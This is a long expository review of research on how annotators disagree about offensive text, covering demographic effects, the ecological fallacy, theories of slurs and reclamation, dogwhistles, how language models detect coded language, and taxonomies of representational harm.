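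The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with outsiders was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.00 for the region that includes China. So regional perspectives exist, at least in some places. But agreement within regions was very low. North Americans had an alpha of 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with everyone else. Two annotators from the same region were slightly less likely to disagree, but still disagreed nearly as much as chance would predict. When the researchers grouped people by moral values instead, the ratio ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, and members of one group agreed more with outsiders than with each other.

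Comments that mentioned religious or sexual minorities and other social groups divided the regions most. Davani and colleagues print three comments for which the majority vote was "offensive" in four regions and "not offensive" in the other four. Each region had only three votes per comment, too few to establish a regional opinion. If exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, each region's majority would be equally likely to go either way, and an even split between the eight regions would be the most likely result.

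### The ecological fallacy

Even a real and well-measured group difference is weak evidence about any one member. Inferring an individual's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy, and the sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely than other residents to be literate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

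Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, apply the idea to ratings of text. White annotators may on average be more likely to label AAE as toxic, but that doesn't mean every White annotator is. Similarly, someone who knows only that an annotator is Black and guesses that they rated the lynching exchange "unsafe" will be wrong about three times in ten.

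### Predicting one person's rating

Researchers can test how informative demographics are by training a model to predict individual ratings with and without demographic data. Two groups did this with the same ratings and seem to have reached opposite conclusions. Deepak Kumar and colleagues had collected the ratings by asking 17,280 Americans to judge the toxicity of 107,620 online comments. Five people rated each comment, and each person rated about twenty comments.

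Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a language model to predict each rating on a scale from 0 to 4. They described the annotator to the model in ordinary sentences, for example as a White woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree. They also had survey answers about which websites the annotator used, whether they had seen toxic comments and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

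| What the model received | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Comment and an identifying number for the annotator | 0.92 |

Demographics cut the error by about 10 percent, and demographics and survey answers together cut it by 22 percent. The identifying number increased the error slightly.

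Orlikowski and colleagues used a different design on a sample of 5,002 annotators from the same data. Their model had a separate final layer for each annotator, which could learn that person's rating habits. They added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also trained versions with annotators assigned to these groups at random. On a score out of 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, predictions for women scored 62.2 without the gender layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. None of the differences was statistically significant for any characteristic.

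Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues asked whether knowing an annotator's demographics is better than knowing nothing about the annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether demographics add anything when a model has already seen how the annotator rates. Demographics might help predict the ratings of an unfamiliar annotator but add little once that annotator's past ratings are available.

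This doesn't explain why the identifying number failed in one study when individual layers worked in the other. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model made poor use of an arbitrary number. They point out that annotators' identities did help an earlier system by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, which was built differently. Its average error on the same data was 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 when it also had annotators' identities.

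According to a footnote in Fleisig and colleagues' paper, fewer than 9 percent of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers fitted more than one annotator, so most combinations identified a single person. Most of the people whose ratings the model had to predict had probably also rated comments in its training data. The model could therefore also have learned how one particular 58-year-old rates comments and used her description to predict her other ratings.

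In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individual annotators rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, from datasets including POPQUORN and DICES. When the model predicted how these annotators would rate new texts, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. Giving the model an identifying number for each annotator improved them much more, and combining the number with demographics brought no further gain. Demographics helped mainly with annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data, and gave no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

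The team also held some annotators out of training entirely, so the model could not have learned their habits. For these annotators, demographics improved the predictions by a negligible amount. This is the fairest test of whether the characteristics themselves are informative, and it is evidence against attributing all of Fleisig and colleagues' improvement to social background. It is weaker evidence about demographics in general, because a model trained on only a few hundred annotators may fail to learn real group patterns, particularly those that appear only on some texts.

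### Baseline, group deviation and residual

If group differences are real, as the regressions suggest, it seems odd that they barely help to predict anyone's rating. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain how both can be true. They treat each rating as a sum:

rating = item baseline + group deviation + individual residual

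The baseline is how readers in general react to the text. The deviation is how readers with this demographic profile differ from that baseline on this text, and the residual is whatever remains. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, a rating is 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive".

No demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation between annotators rating the same text in D3CODE, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN, or 1.7 percent in DICES. Overall, two annotators gave the same answer 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same demographic group changed this rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

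A small share of the variation can still be a noticeable gap between groups. For example, if readers fall into two groups of equal size, half of all readers find a text offensive, and group membership explains 6.2 percent of the variation, then about 62 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other find the text offensive. Yet guessing an individual's answer from their group would be wrong 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing at random.

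A difference between group averages may barely improve predictions of individual answers. Suppose 30 percent of all readers find a text offensive, but 35 percent of one group do. Someone who knows only the overall rate predicts 0.30 for a member of the group, while someone who knows the group's rate predicts 0.35. Each member's actual answer is 0 or 1, so even the better prediction misses by at least 0.35. Its average squared error is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, which is the residual variance. Predicting 0.30 instead adds 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.23. Knowing the group's rate therefore removes about 1 percent of the squared error.

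Now suppose we want to predict the average answer of 100 members of the group. Individual differences mostly cancel out, so the residual variance falls to 0.2275 ÷ 100 = 0.002275. The variance from the group's shift stays at 0.0025, because every member shares that shift. Knowing the shift therefore removes 0.0025 of the total variance of 0.004775, or about 52 percent.

| Members averaged | Squared error without the shift | Squared error with the shift | Error removed |
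|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23000 | 0.22750 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.02525 | 0.02275 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.00478 | 0.00228 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.00273 | 0.00023 | 92% |

The demographic information is the same in every row, and only the noise changes. The calculation assumes that the members' quirks are independent. If all 100 came from one online forum where people share a sense of humour, averaging would not remove the effect of that humour.

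The example also shows why some tests find no benefit. A model that must answer yes or no will predict "not offensive" for this reader whether the probability is 0.30 or 0.35, so the better estimate doesn't improve its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models' predictions on the three datasets. They prompted nine models and trained four, with and without the annotator's demographic profile. In one version, they told the model to reason about how that profile might affect the reading. For the prompted models, accuracy on individual ratings stayed at about 0.59 in every version, but the squared error in estimating how many annotators would find a text offensive fell from 0.191 without demographics to 0.128 with reasoning about them. For the trained models, this error fell from 0.120 to 0.075, while accuracy on individual ratings fell slightly.

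Knowledge about groups probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. A model that sees only the comment gives the same yes or no for every annotator, so it estimates that either 0 or 100 percent of them are offended. Profiles make the answers vary, which moves the estimate toward the middle, where the true share usually lies. Random profiles might produce some of the same improvement, and a control with shuffled groups, like the one Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023, would show how much.

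Profiles also seem to lead models to predict more disagreement among people. When models without profiles were asked directly what share of a broad public a text would offend, they put it below 10 percent for 37.1 percent of the texts. The true share was that low for only 16.8 percent. When models reasoned about profiles, they estimated a share below 10 percent for 25.6 percent of the texts, which is closer but still too many.

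Models that reasoned about the profile did better than chance at identifying which groups were generally stricter. They were much worse at predicting how a group would react to a particular text. Among texts where a group departed from its usual tendency, the best models predicted the direction of the departure less than four percentage points more often than chance. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model's reasoning also included the claim that women are more sensitive to certain insults, which is an instance of the ecological fallacy.

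### Differences over ordinary words

A large residual, like a low alpha, can come from carelessness as well as from real differences in reading, and the only way to separate the two is to check whether people give the same answer twice. But psychologists have found that individuals differ widely even over everyday vocabulary, which suggests that much of the residual reflects real differences.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people how similar various things were and which features each had. They then clustered the answers to estimate how many versions of each concept exist in the population. Even common nouns had at least ten to thirty. If ten versions of a word's meaning were equally common, two people picked at random would share one only a tenth of the time. Yet participants tended to believe, wrongly, that other people meant the same by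 a word as they did. These differences are closer to denotation than to connotation, but people who differ over what a word covers are also likely to differ over what it suggests.

Ratings of emotional tone are closer to connotation. In norming studies, psychologists ask many people to rate single words, for example on a nine-point scale from unhappy to happy, and publish the averages. *Statistical Relationships Between Phonological Form, Emotional Valence and Arousal of Spanish Words* reports a typical spread of individual ratings around a word's average of 1.27 points for about 14,000 Spanish words and 1.68 points for a large set of English words. A word rated neutral on average may therefore be mildly pleasant to one reader and mildly unpleasant to another.

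The average ratings of demographic groups, by contrast, are very similar. In *Affective Norms for 4900 Polish Words Reload (ANPW_R)*, women's and men's average ratings of how pleasant words are correlate at 0.964. In *Affective Norms for Italian Words in Older Adults*, the corresponding correlation between younger and older adults is 0.93, and their overall means differ by only 0.14 points. The two age groups agree less about how exciting words are, with a correlation of 0.58. *Valence and Arousal Ratings for 420 Finnish Nouns by Age and Gender* also reports some effects of age and gender, but they are weaker than the effects of the words themselves.

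These correlations are high partly because they compare averages. Averaging removes differences between individuals, as in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers on abstract concepts, criticizes norming studies for assuming that these differences cancel out. Word lists also range from plainly horrible words to plainly delightful ones, so almost any two groups will rank them similarly. Words that social groups disagree about, especially reclaimed slurs, make up a tiny part of such a list and hardly affect the correlation.

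Gender, age and education had modest effects on the social meanings readers found in online comments in *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026). The study asked 543 people in Britain and the United States to mark meanings such as support, status, conflict or fun in comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. The platform a comment came from had the largest effect, though this may only mean that people write different things on Instagram than on Reddit. In one Instagram comment, men saw romance and women saw admiration. But comments received fewer than five annotations on average, so this split may be due as much to who happened to read the comment as to gender.

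### What the categories leave out

All these estimates depend on the demographic categories that researchers use. "Black" in POPQUORN covers people who grew up speaking AAE and people who have never spoken it, and that difference may matter more than race for what a sentence in AAE connotes to them. Aroyo and colleagues used three age groups and a few ethnic groups, and expect that finer divisions would reveal more systematic differences. Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation or analyse caste, because they wanted categories that work in every country. A coarse category averages over people who react in opposite ways, so the 6.2 percent is a ceiling only for the characteristics that the datasets recorded, taken one at a time, and social background as a whole could explain more.

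The samples may also be more alike than the populations they represent. A participant in Egypt who reads English fluently and answers online surveys is not a typical Egyptian, and may be more like a Canadian participant than most Egyptians are. Matching a sample to the census on sex, age and race does not correct this. Fluency is also hard to judge. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa. The first group may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some participants elsewhere were rating the connotations of comments they had not fully understood.

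Quality checks can exclude annotators who sincerely disagree along with those who are careless. Homan and colleagues looked for annotators who disagreed with others unusually often, among other warning signs, and inspected their answers by hand before excluding them. An attentive person with rare opinions would also be flagged this way. In the balanced part of DICES, the exclusions removed six of 29 Black annotators and none of the 22 Latino annotators. These numbers are too small to show bias, but the exclusions could shift a comparison between groups of this size.

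Demographics may predict ratings because they correlate with beliefs. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) asked annotators about their attitudes as well as their identities and had them rate vulgar posts, anti-Black posts and posts in AAE. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to find posts in AAE toxic. According to Homan and colleagues' summary, demographics were more clearly associated with ratings of the anti-Black posts than with ratings of the AAE or vulgar ones. Similarly, Fleisig and colleagues found that whether someone thought toxic comments were a problem predicted ratings about as well as race did, and better than gender, age or education.

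Whether a researcher should adjust for beliefs depends on how people came to hold them. Suppose Black readers rate a post as more offensive because experience has taught them to take racism seriously. Their background then affects their reading through that belief, and an analysis that holds the belief constant will understate the effect of background. If people instead hold the belief for reasons unrelated to race, and it is simply more common in one group, an unadjusted comparison overstates the effect of race. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single survey taken after the rating task. The distinction matters less for predicting how a particular reader will react, and asking about the belief may give more accurate predictions and be less intrusive than asking about race.

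## Words that insiders and outsiders read differently

Race, gender and age explain little of how people rate a typical comment, but some words look like exceptions. Reclaimed slurs, which a targeted group has adopted for its own use, can sound affectionate between two members of that group and hateful from a stranger. Dogwhistles are terms with a hidden message that only part of an audience notices. Most people listening to a political speech may hear one as an ordinary phrase, while the rest take it as a sign that the speaker is one of them. If group membership fixes the connotation of any words, it should fix the connotation of reclaimed slurs and dogwhistles.

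### Where a slur's offence comes from

Most philosophers who write about slurs think the words offend because of what they mean. On one version of this view, contempt is part of a slur's denotation, so calling someone by the word amounts to claiming that they deserve contempt for belonging to the group. On others, the word only suggests or presupposes the speaker's contempt. Either way, a member of the group who uses the word is insulting herself unless it has a second meaning. Lo Guercio and Carranza (2025) point out in *A metapragmatic stereotype‐based account of reclamation* that some defenders of the view therefore treat reclamation as a change of meaning.

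Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, argue that slurs have no contemptuous meaning. Their example is "mudblood", the insult in the Harry Potter books for wizards whose parents have no magic. "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" is coherent, though it would still offend her. If "mudblood" meant something contemptuous, the sentence should sound as contradictory as saying that a period lasts two weeks but not a fortnight. The word offends even in a sentence that only counts its letters.

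In 2013, Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that slurs offend because society prohibits them. This explains why quoting a slur can offend. It also explains why insiders can use one without offending, since a prohibition can exempt the people it protects. But it doesn't explain why an insider's use can express affection.

Lepore has since given up this theory, partly because people also take offence when nobody has used a prohibited word. In one incident, an instructor explained to a class that Mandarin speakers often use their word for "that" as a filler, then said the word, which sounds like the n-word. Some people were outraged, although he had told them which word was coming. In another, a doughnut company replaced each "o" in "congratulations" with a doughnut, so part of the word resembled a racial slur. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that slurs offend because of their sound and spelling,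 which call up associations rooted in history. On this account, insiders can soften a slur by changing its form, as many Black speakers do when they end the n-word in "-a" instead of "-er". Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that a sound or spelling offends because people recognise it as a form of a particular word. This explains most slurs well, but the Mandarin case less easily.

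Other theories focus on the speaker's choice of word. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg thought that slurs mean the same as neutral names for the same groups, and that people who choose a slur align themselves with those who habitually use it. In *The Social Life of Slurs* (2016), he complained that other theorists had concentrated on what slurs convey about their targets and neglected what they convey about the groups that use them.

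In *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, Bolinger (2017) sets out conditions under which a speaker's choice of words signals an attitude. Everyone must know that one expression is associated with certain attitudes and that another expression for the same thing is not. The speaker must also know this and be free to use either. In her mild example, a man signals disrespect by calling his mother "my old lady" when he could have said "my mother". A slur signals something worse in the same way, whether or not the speaker intends it.

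Because the signal depends on who typically uses a word and why, it can change with the speaker. Bolinger notes that the n-word has more hostile associations when a white middle-class man uses it than when a Black hip-hop artist does. In the Bayesian account of inferred motive, the speaker's group is further evidence. Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, objects that both theories give the neutral alternative too large a role. Bolinger anticipates one form of this objection, the case of a language whose only name for a group is offensive. She suggests that the offence would then come from another source, such as evidence that the speaker belongs to a community that despises the group.

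### Insular and pride reclamation

Outsiders can acceptably use some reclaimed words freely and others hardly at all. *Pride and Prejudiced* (Jeshion, 2020) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use a slur publicly to express pride in who they are, and present it as a suitable name for the group. In insular reclamation, they use it among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, without offering it to outsiders.

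"Queer" is the standard example of pride reclamation. At New York's 1990 Gay Pride Parade, activists handed out flyers headed "Queers Read This" that urged people to adopt the word as a form of resistance (Jusińska, 2021, *Slur Reclamation*). Outsiders now use the word in the names of academic fields and television programmes. The n-word is the standard example of insular reclamation. Black speakers' use of it does not give other people permission to use it, because they are not part of the camaraderie it expresses.

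Jusińska also describes the philosopher Claudia Bianchi's theory that insiders use slurs ironically. In Bianchi's example, two gay friends are discussing a new colleague, and one uses a slur to say he is sure the man is gay. He is mocking people who despise gay men by echoing them. Irony works only if the audience can tell that the speaker rejects the attitude he is echoing, and the fact that he is gay is strong evidence that he does. An outsider who uses the slur ironically may reject that attitude just as firmly, but anyone who overhears him could take him for a bigot. Jusińska thinks Jeshion and Bianchi are both partly right, because ironic uses can become so common that the word acquires a new meaning.

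According to all these accounts, an insider's use of such a word can be harmless as long as the audience knows or can guess that the speaker is an insider, but readers of an anonymous post often can't tell.

### Insiders judging real posts

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether members of a targeted community agree about posts containing slurs for that community. They recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each annotator judged 100 posts containing one slur for a community they belonged to: the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) or the b-word (a slur for women). They said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if the author were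 an insider and then if the author were an outsider.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Each figure is roughly the average of the alphas for seven questions. Annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, though alpha never exceeded 0.33. They agreed much less about whether a slur was reclaimed and, if so, in which of Jeshion's two ways, with an alpha of 0.05 for the n-word.

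Averaged over the three slurs, alpha for the reporting question was 0.18 when annotators supposed the author was an insider and 0.15 when they supposed the author was an outsider. This small difference comes entirely from the n-word, for which alpha was 0.17 for insiders and −0.06 for outsiders. For the other two slurs, annotators agreed more when they supposed the author was an outsider.

Black annotators could be nearly unanimous that outsiders shouldn't use the n-word and still have an alpha as low as −0.06. Suppose each of six annotators would report 95 of 100 posts by outsiders, and each makes exceptions for a different five. Any two of them agree on 90 posts. But when nearly all answers are the same, chance alone would produce about as much agreement, so alpha is about −0.05.

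Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's widely used automated judge (a model that scores texts in place of human readers). For each post, they took the difference between Perspective's "identity attack" score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who would report the post.

| Slur | Average difference if the author is an insider | Average difference if the author is an outsider |
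|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Some of this mismatch is unavoidable with so few annotators. If exactly half of a community would report a post, the share in a random sample of six people would differ from one half by 0.16 on average. Sampling error could therefore explain much of the smaller differences in the table, but not the difference of 0.42. Perspective API also receives only the text, so it gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. For the n-word, that score is much closer to how insiders judge outsiders' use of the word than to how they judge one another's.

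The table also shows that the author's group mattered to many of the insider annotators, though they may disagree about a given post. The score for each post stays the same across a row, so the change from 0.42 to 0.14 must come from annotators changing their answers. Supposing a different author must have moved the share who would report a post containing the n-word by at least 28 percentage points on average.

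Some of the worst mismatches involved posts that a knowledgeable reader would find harmless. In one, the poster marvelled at someone smoking twenty cigarettes at once and used the British slang word for cigarettes, which is also a homophobic slur. The post's score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if an insider had written it. Another post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

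Annotators' knowledge also differed. When one post joked that women wanted "a lemonade moment", one reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense. In later interviews, a trans participant said they did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as a word for gay men who are not trans. By that standard, they were an outsider to a slur that Chance and colleagues had assigned to the whole LGBTQIA+ community. Both participants who discussed the n-word said their boundaries around it had shifted as they joined new communities and learned more about its history.

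Chance and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise, because each slur had only six to nine annotators, and AI researchers are an unusual sample of any community. The annotators' similar education may have made them agree more than the wider community would. Other factors probably made them agree less: some were not native speakers of English, nobody received training, and the posts came without profiles or replies. Several also found the question about reclamation hard to answer because they could not imagine an insider writing the post.

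All the study's annotators were insiders, so it can't show whether insiders agree with one another more than with outsiders. Low agreement among insiders is evidence that belonging to a group doesn't determine how someone reads a slur, but membership could still make a large difference on average.

### An earlier study with much higher agreement

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) seemed to find near-consensus in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and turned them into 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They filled the gap with eight different slurs and asked six gender-queer annotators to judge the results, two for each version.

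The annotators judged 15.5 percent of the texts harmful if the author was an insider and 82.4 percent if the author was an outsider. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80 for insider authors and 0.60 for outsider authors. Like alpha, kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance.

Differences in the instructions to annotators probably explain much of the contrast between Dorn and colleagues' results and those of Chance and colleagues. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators eleven criteria for harm, and nine of them, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, applied only if the author was an outsider. Annotators who followed the criteria closely would have excused most posts by insiders, whatever they thought of them. Chance and colleagues asked people what they would want reported, which leaves more room for personal reactions. Dorn and colleagues also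 removed 88 texts on which one annotator had seen definite harm and the other none.

Dorn and colleagues then tested two toxicity classifiers, including Perspective API, and three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. When they told LLaMA 2 that an insider had written each text, only 18 percent of the texts it flagged were harmful according to annotators, barely better than if it had flagged every text. Giving it four worked examples with explanations raised the figure to 40 percent. The models did even worse on texts that made the author's membership obvious, for example by saying "us". All three language models are long obsolete, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

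### Dogwhistles

Almost everyone recognises the n-word, but they have to work out who is using it and why. A dogwhistle works only if part of the audience doesn't recognise it. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Many evangelical Christians knew the phrase from a hymn, while other listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric.

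The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready explain such cases with Burnett's social meaning games, where listeners guess the type of person speaking. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a politician shares her evangelical faith, and that a politician who does is ten times as likely to use a certain phrase from a hymn as one who doesn't. Hearing the phrase raises her estimate to 81 percent. A listener who doesn't know the hymn thinks both types of politician are equally likely to use the phrase, so his estimate stays at 30 percent.

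Henderson and McCready argue that in other cases, recognising the type of speaker also changes what listeners think the words refer to. For example, a politician who blames poverty on the culture of the "inner city" seems to be talking about a place, but listeners who recognise him as someone with certain views about race take him to mean Black people. He can deny it because the phrase doesn't literally mean that. Henderson and McCready use this deniability to argue that the hidden message is not part of the phrase's conventional meaning.

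Membership matters here mainly because it gives people the relevant knowledge, which they can also acquire in other ways. A journalist who covers extremist forums may understand their codes better than a new recruit. Someone who grew up in an evangelical church and left it still knows the hymn.

A model can likewise learn a code from text without belonging to any group. In 2023, Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of more than 300 dogwhistles and asked GPT-3 to explain their hidden meanings. GPT-3 did better when the prompt included help such as a definition of a dogwhistle, according to *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language. Mendelsohn and colleagues also found that Perspective API rated hateful sentences as less toxic when a dogwhistle replaced the usual name for the group. When Perspective API misjudges reclaimed slurs, it often rates harmless uses as toxic.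 A tendency to react to conspicuous words would explain both kinds of error.

Explaining a coded term on request is easier than noticing it in a sentence. *ToxiFrench* (2025) gives an example from French forums where "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. One comment said that something was no more expensive than "teachers and Swedes", and GPT-4o-mini read it as a remark about prices. A French annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake, and the model's answer would have counted as correct in a dataset built on that annotator's labels.

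More recent tests cover related kinds of coded language, which writers often use to get past filters rather than to exclude human readers. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on disguised wording in Chinese customer reviews. Gemini caught the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek best balanced detection against false alarms. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The models detected coded expressions best when the prompt described the methods people use to disguise meaning. This approach may generalise better than a glossary, since people constantly invent new codes, but it may be less useful for true dogwhistles such as "inner city", whose wording looks ordinary.

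There is less evidence about whether models produce dogwhistles. GPT-3 listed many when Mendelsohn and colleagues asked it to, but that doesn't show how often a model uses one without being asked for it, for example when someone requests a speech that will appeal to certain voters.

### When a model writes the word

A language model is not Black, gay or evangelical, and theories of slurs differ on how much that matters. If Stojnić and Lepore are right, it matters very little. The doughnut advertisement caused offence although nobody had chosen a slur, so a generated slur should offend too. On the prohibition theory, the exemption for insiders doesn't cover a model, so its use of the word breaks the prohibition, or at least its developer does by allowing it.

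Bolinger separates three questions: whether someone takes offence, whether the evidence makes it reasonable to do so, and whether the offence is morally justified. She thinks a listener may reasonably take offence at a slur even if the speaker didn't know what it was and didn't endorse any contempt. Someone who mistakes a generated slur for a human's is in a similar position to that listener. A reader who knows that the text came from a chatbot has less reason to infer contempt. But Bolinger does not excuse speakers who ought to have known better, and that standard could apply to a company whose chatbot uses slurs, because it had every opportunity to learn how people would take them.

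Jeshion's distinction suggests that models should not treat all reclaimed words alike. A chatbot can call a film festival "queer", as any outsider can, because the people who reclaimed the word offered it for public use. It can't use the n-word as an insider does, even by copying the style of Black users who say it to each other, because it has no part in the experience that their camaraderie depends on.

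Often, however, a person is responsible for the wording. If a Black novelist asks a model for dialogue between two friends and publishes it under her own name, readers will judge any slurs in it as her choice. If someone asks for an exact translation of a racist letter, no neutral word would be accurate. Under Bolinger's theory, this is a forced choice, so it signals nothing about the attitudes of whoever makes it.

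A language model can produce a dogwhistle by accident. For example, it might write an innocent sentence about Swedes that regulars of certain French forums read as coded. When a politician denies that a phrase was a dogwhistle, listeners can check the denial against his record and his friends. Readers have less to check a model's text against, because its other conversations are mostly private, and its developers may truthfully say that nobody intended the message. But if a campaign worker requested the text and recognised the code before publishing it, the campaign did intend the message.

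## When a connotation becomes a harm, and to whom

A campaign's intent helps determine whether it deserves blame for a dogwhistle, but not whether the dogwhistle harmed anyone. Researchers in language technology came late to the question of harm. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, searched the field's main archive for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results, one of them a book review. Until researchers began working with social media posts, they mostly used newspapers and novels, so their work rarely affected a living author.

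Hovy and Spruit described four problems. Exclusion happens when a model learns from one population's language and works badly for everyone else. Overgeneralisation happens when software draws a wrong conclusion about someone and, for example, congratulates them on their retirement on their thirtieth birthday. That mistake is funny, but a wrong guess about someone's religion or sexual orientation might not be. Exposure concerns what researchers pay attention to. If they keep reporting that a group's language is hard to process, people may come to think of the group as difficult. Dual use means that a tool built for a good purpose also serves a bad one, as when software that decodes slang helps a censor.

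Most of this concerns software that analyses text, and it does not cover a chatbot whose wording sounds insulting. The idea of exposure comes closest, because it describes how repetition can give a group a bad connotation even if no single statement is objectionable.

### What 146 papers meant by "bias"

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was wrong with the bias they measured. "Racial bias" could refer to how a model portrays people, as when it associates African American names with unpleasant words, or to how software treats writers, as when a toxicity classifier penalises tweets in African American English.

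Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers using a distinction that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others drew in 2017. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly. It causes representational harm when it shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) separates the two with the example of a system that labels an applicant a credit risk but approves her loan anyway. She has lost no money, but if the label is wrong and she believes it, she may think less of herself.

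Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers justified research on stereotypes by speculating that the stereotypes might later affect job applications, without checking whether they did. Twenty-three papers gave a vague motivation or none. Another 47 pointed to a questionable correlation, such as one between a model's output and a group's names, but gave no apparent moral reason for objecting to it.

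Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Calling Basoah's AAE chatbot "biased" would not answer those questions. A more specific claim would be that its misplaced "be" makes AAE look like broken English and so demeans everyone who speaks it. Another would be that it made particular participants feel insulted. A linguist could support the first claim without asking the participants, but the second depends on what they report. Vagueness about harm still causes practical problems. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate language models. They said they often could not use published tests, in some cases because the tests did not measure what they cared about.

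### Harm as something words do

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to supply the missing precision with the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people do things by speaking. Austin separated the words (the locution) from what the speaker does in uttering them (the illocution) and from their effects on the world (the perlocution). Corvi and colleagues also distinguish the illocutionary effect, which is what automatically becomes true once the act has taken place. Their example is a request for salt, and the right-hand column applies the same analysis to a mild stereotype.

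| Part of the speech act | "Can you pass the salt?" | "Old people don't understand computers" |
|---|---|---|
| Locution | These words in this order | These words in this order |
| Illocution | A request | A generalisation about old people |
| Illocutionary effect | The hearer now has a request to answer | The text has stereotyped old people |
| Perlocutionary effects | Someone passes the salt, or throws it | A manager believes the sentence and rejects an older applicant |

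Corvi and colleagues define a representational harm as a perlocutionary effect that occurs when a model's output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. They also define three kinds of illocution that have this effect.

Stereotyping presents members of a group as alike and different from other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of genuine membership. For example, the stereotype that old people don't understand computers implies that a retired programmer isn't really old. Demeaning also sets a group apart and lowers it, but doesn't make the trait a test of membership. Someone who says "Old people are such babies" doesn't mean that babyishness is what makes a person old. Erasure hides differences that matter. The question "Aren't people in their sixties and people in their nineties basically the same?"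 ignores that the two groups may need quite different things.

A flattering sentence can fall under these definitions. Corvi and colleagues class "so brave in the face of so much adversity", said of a whole group, as demeaning because it reduces people to one admirable trait, though some members of the group would take it as a compliment. To entrench a hierarchy, a text has to do more than mention a group, such as present the group's low position as right, offer a reason for it or encourage people to act on it. Corvi and colleagues think it is harmless to ask where the local gay community likes to meet, or to say that gay people may face discrimination at work.

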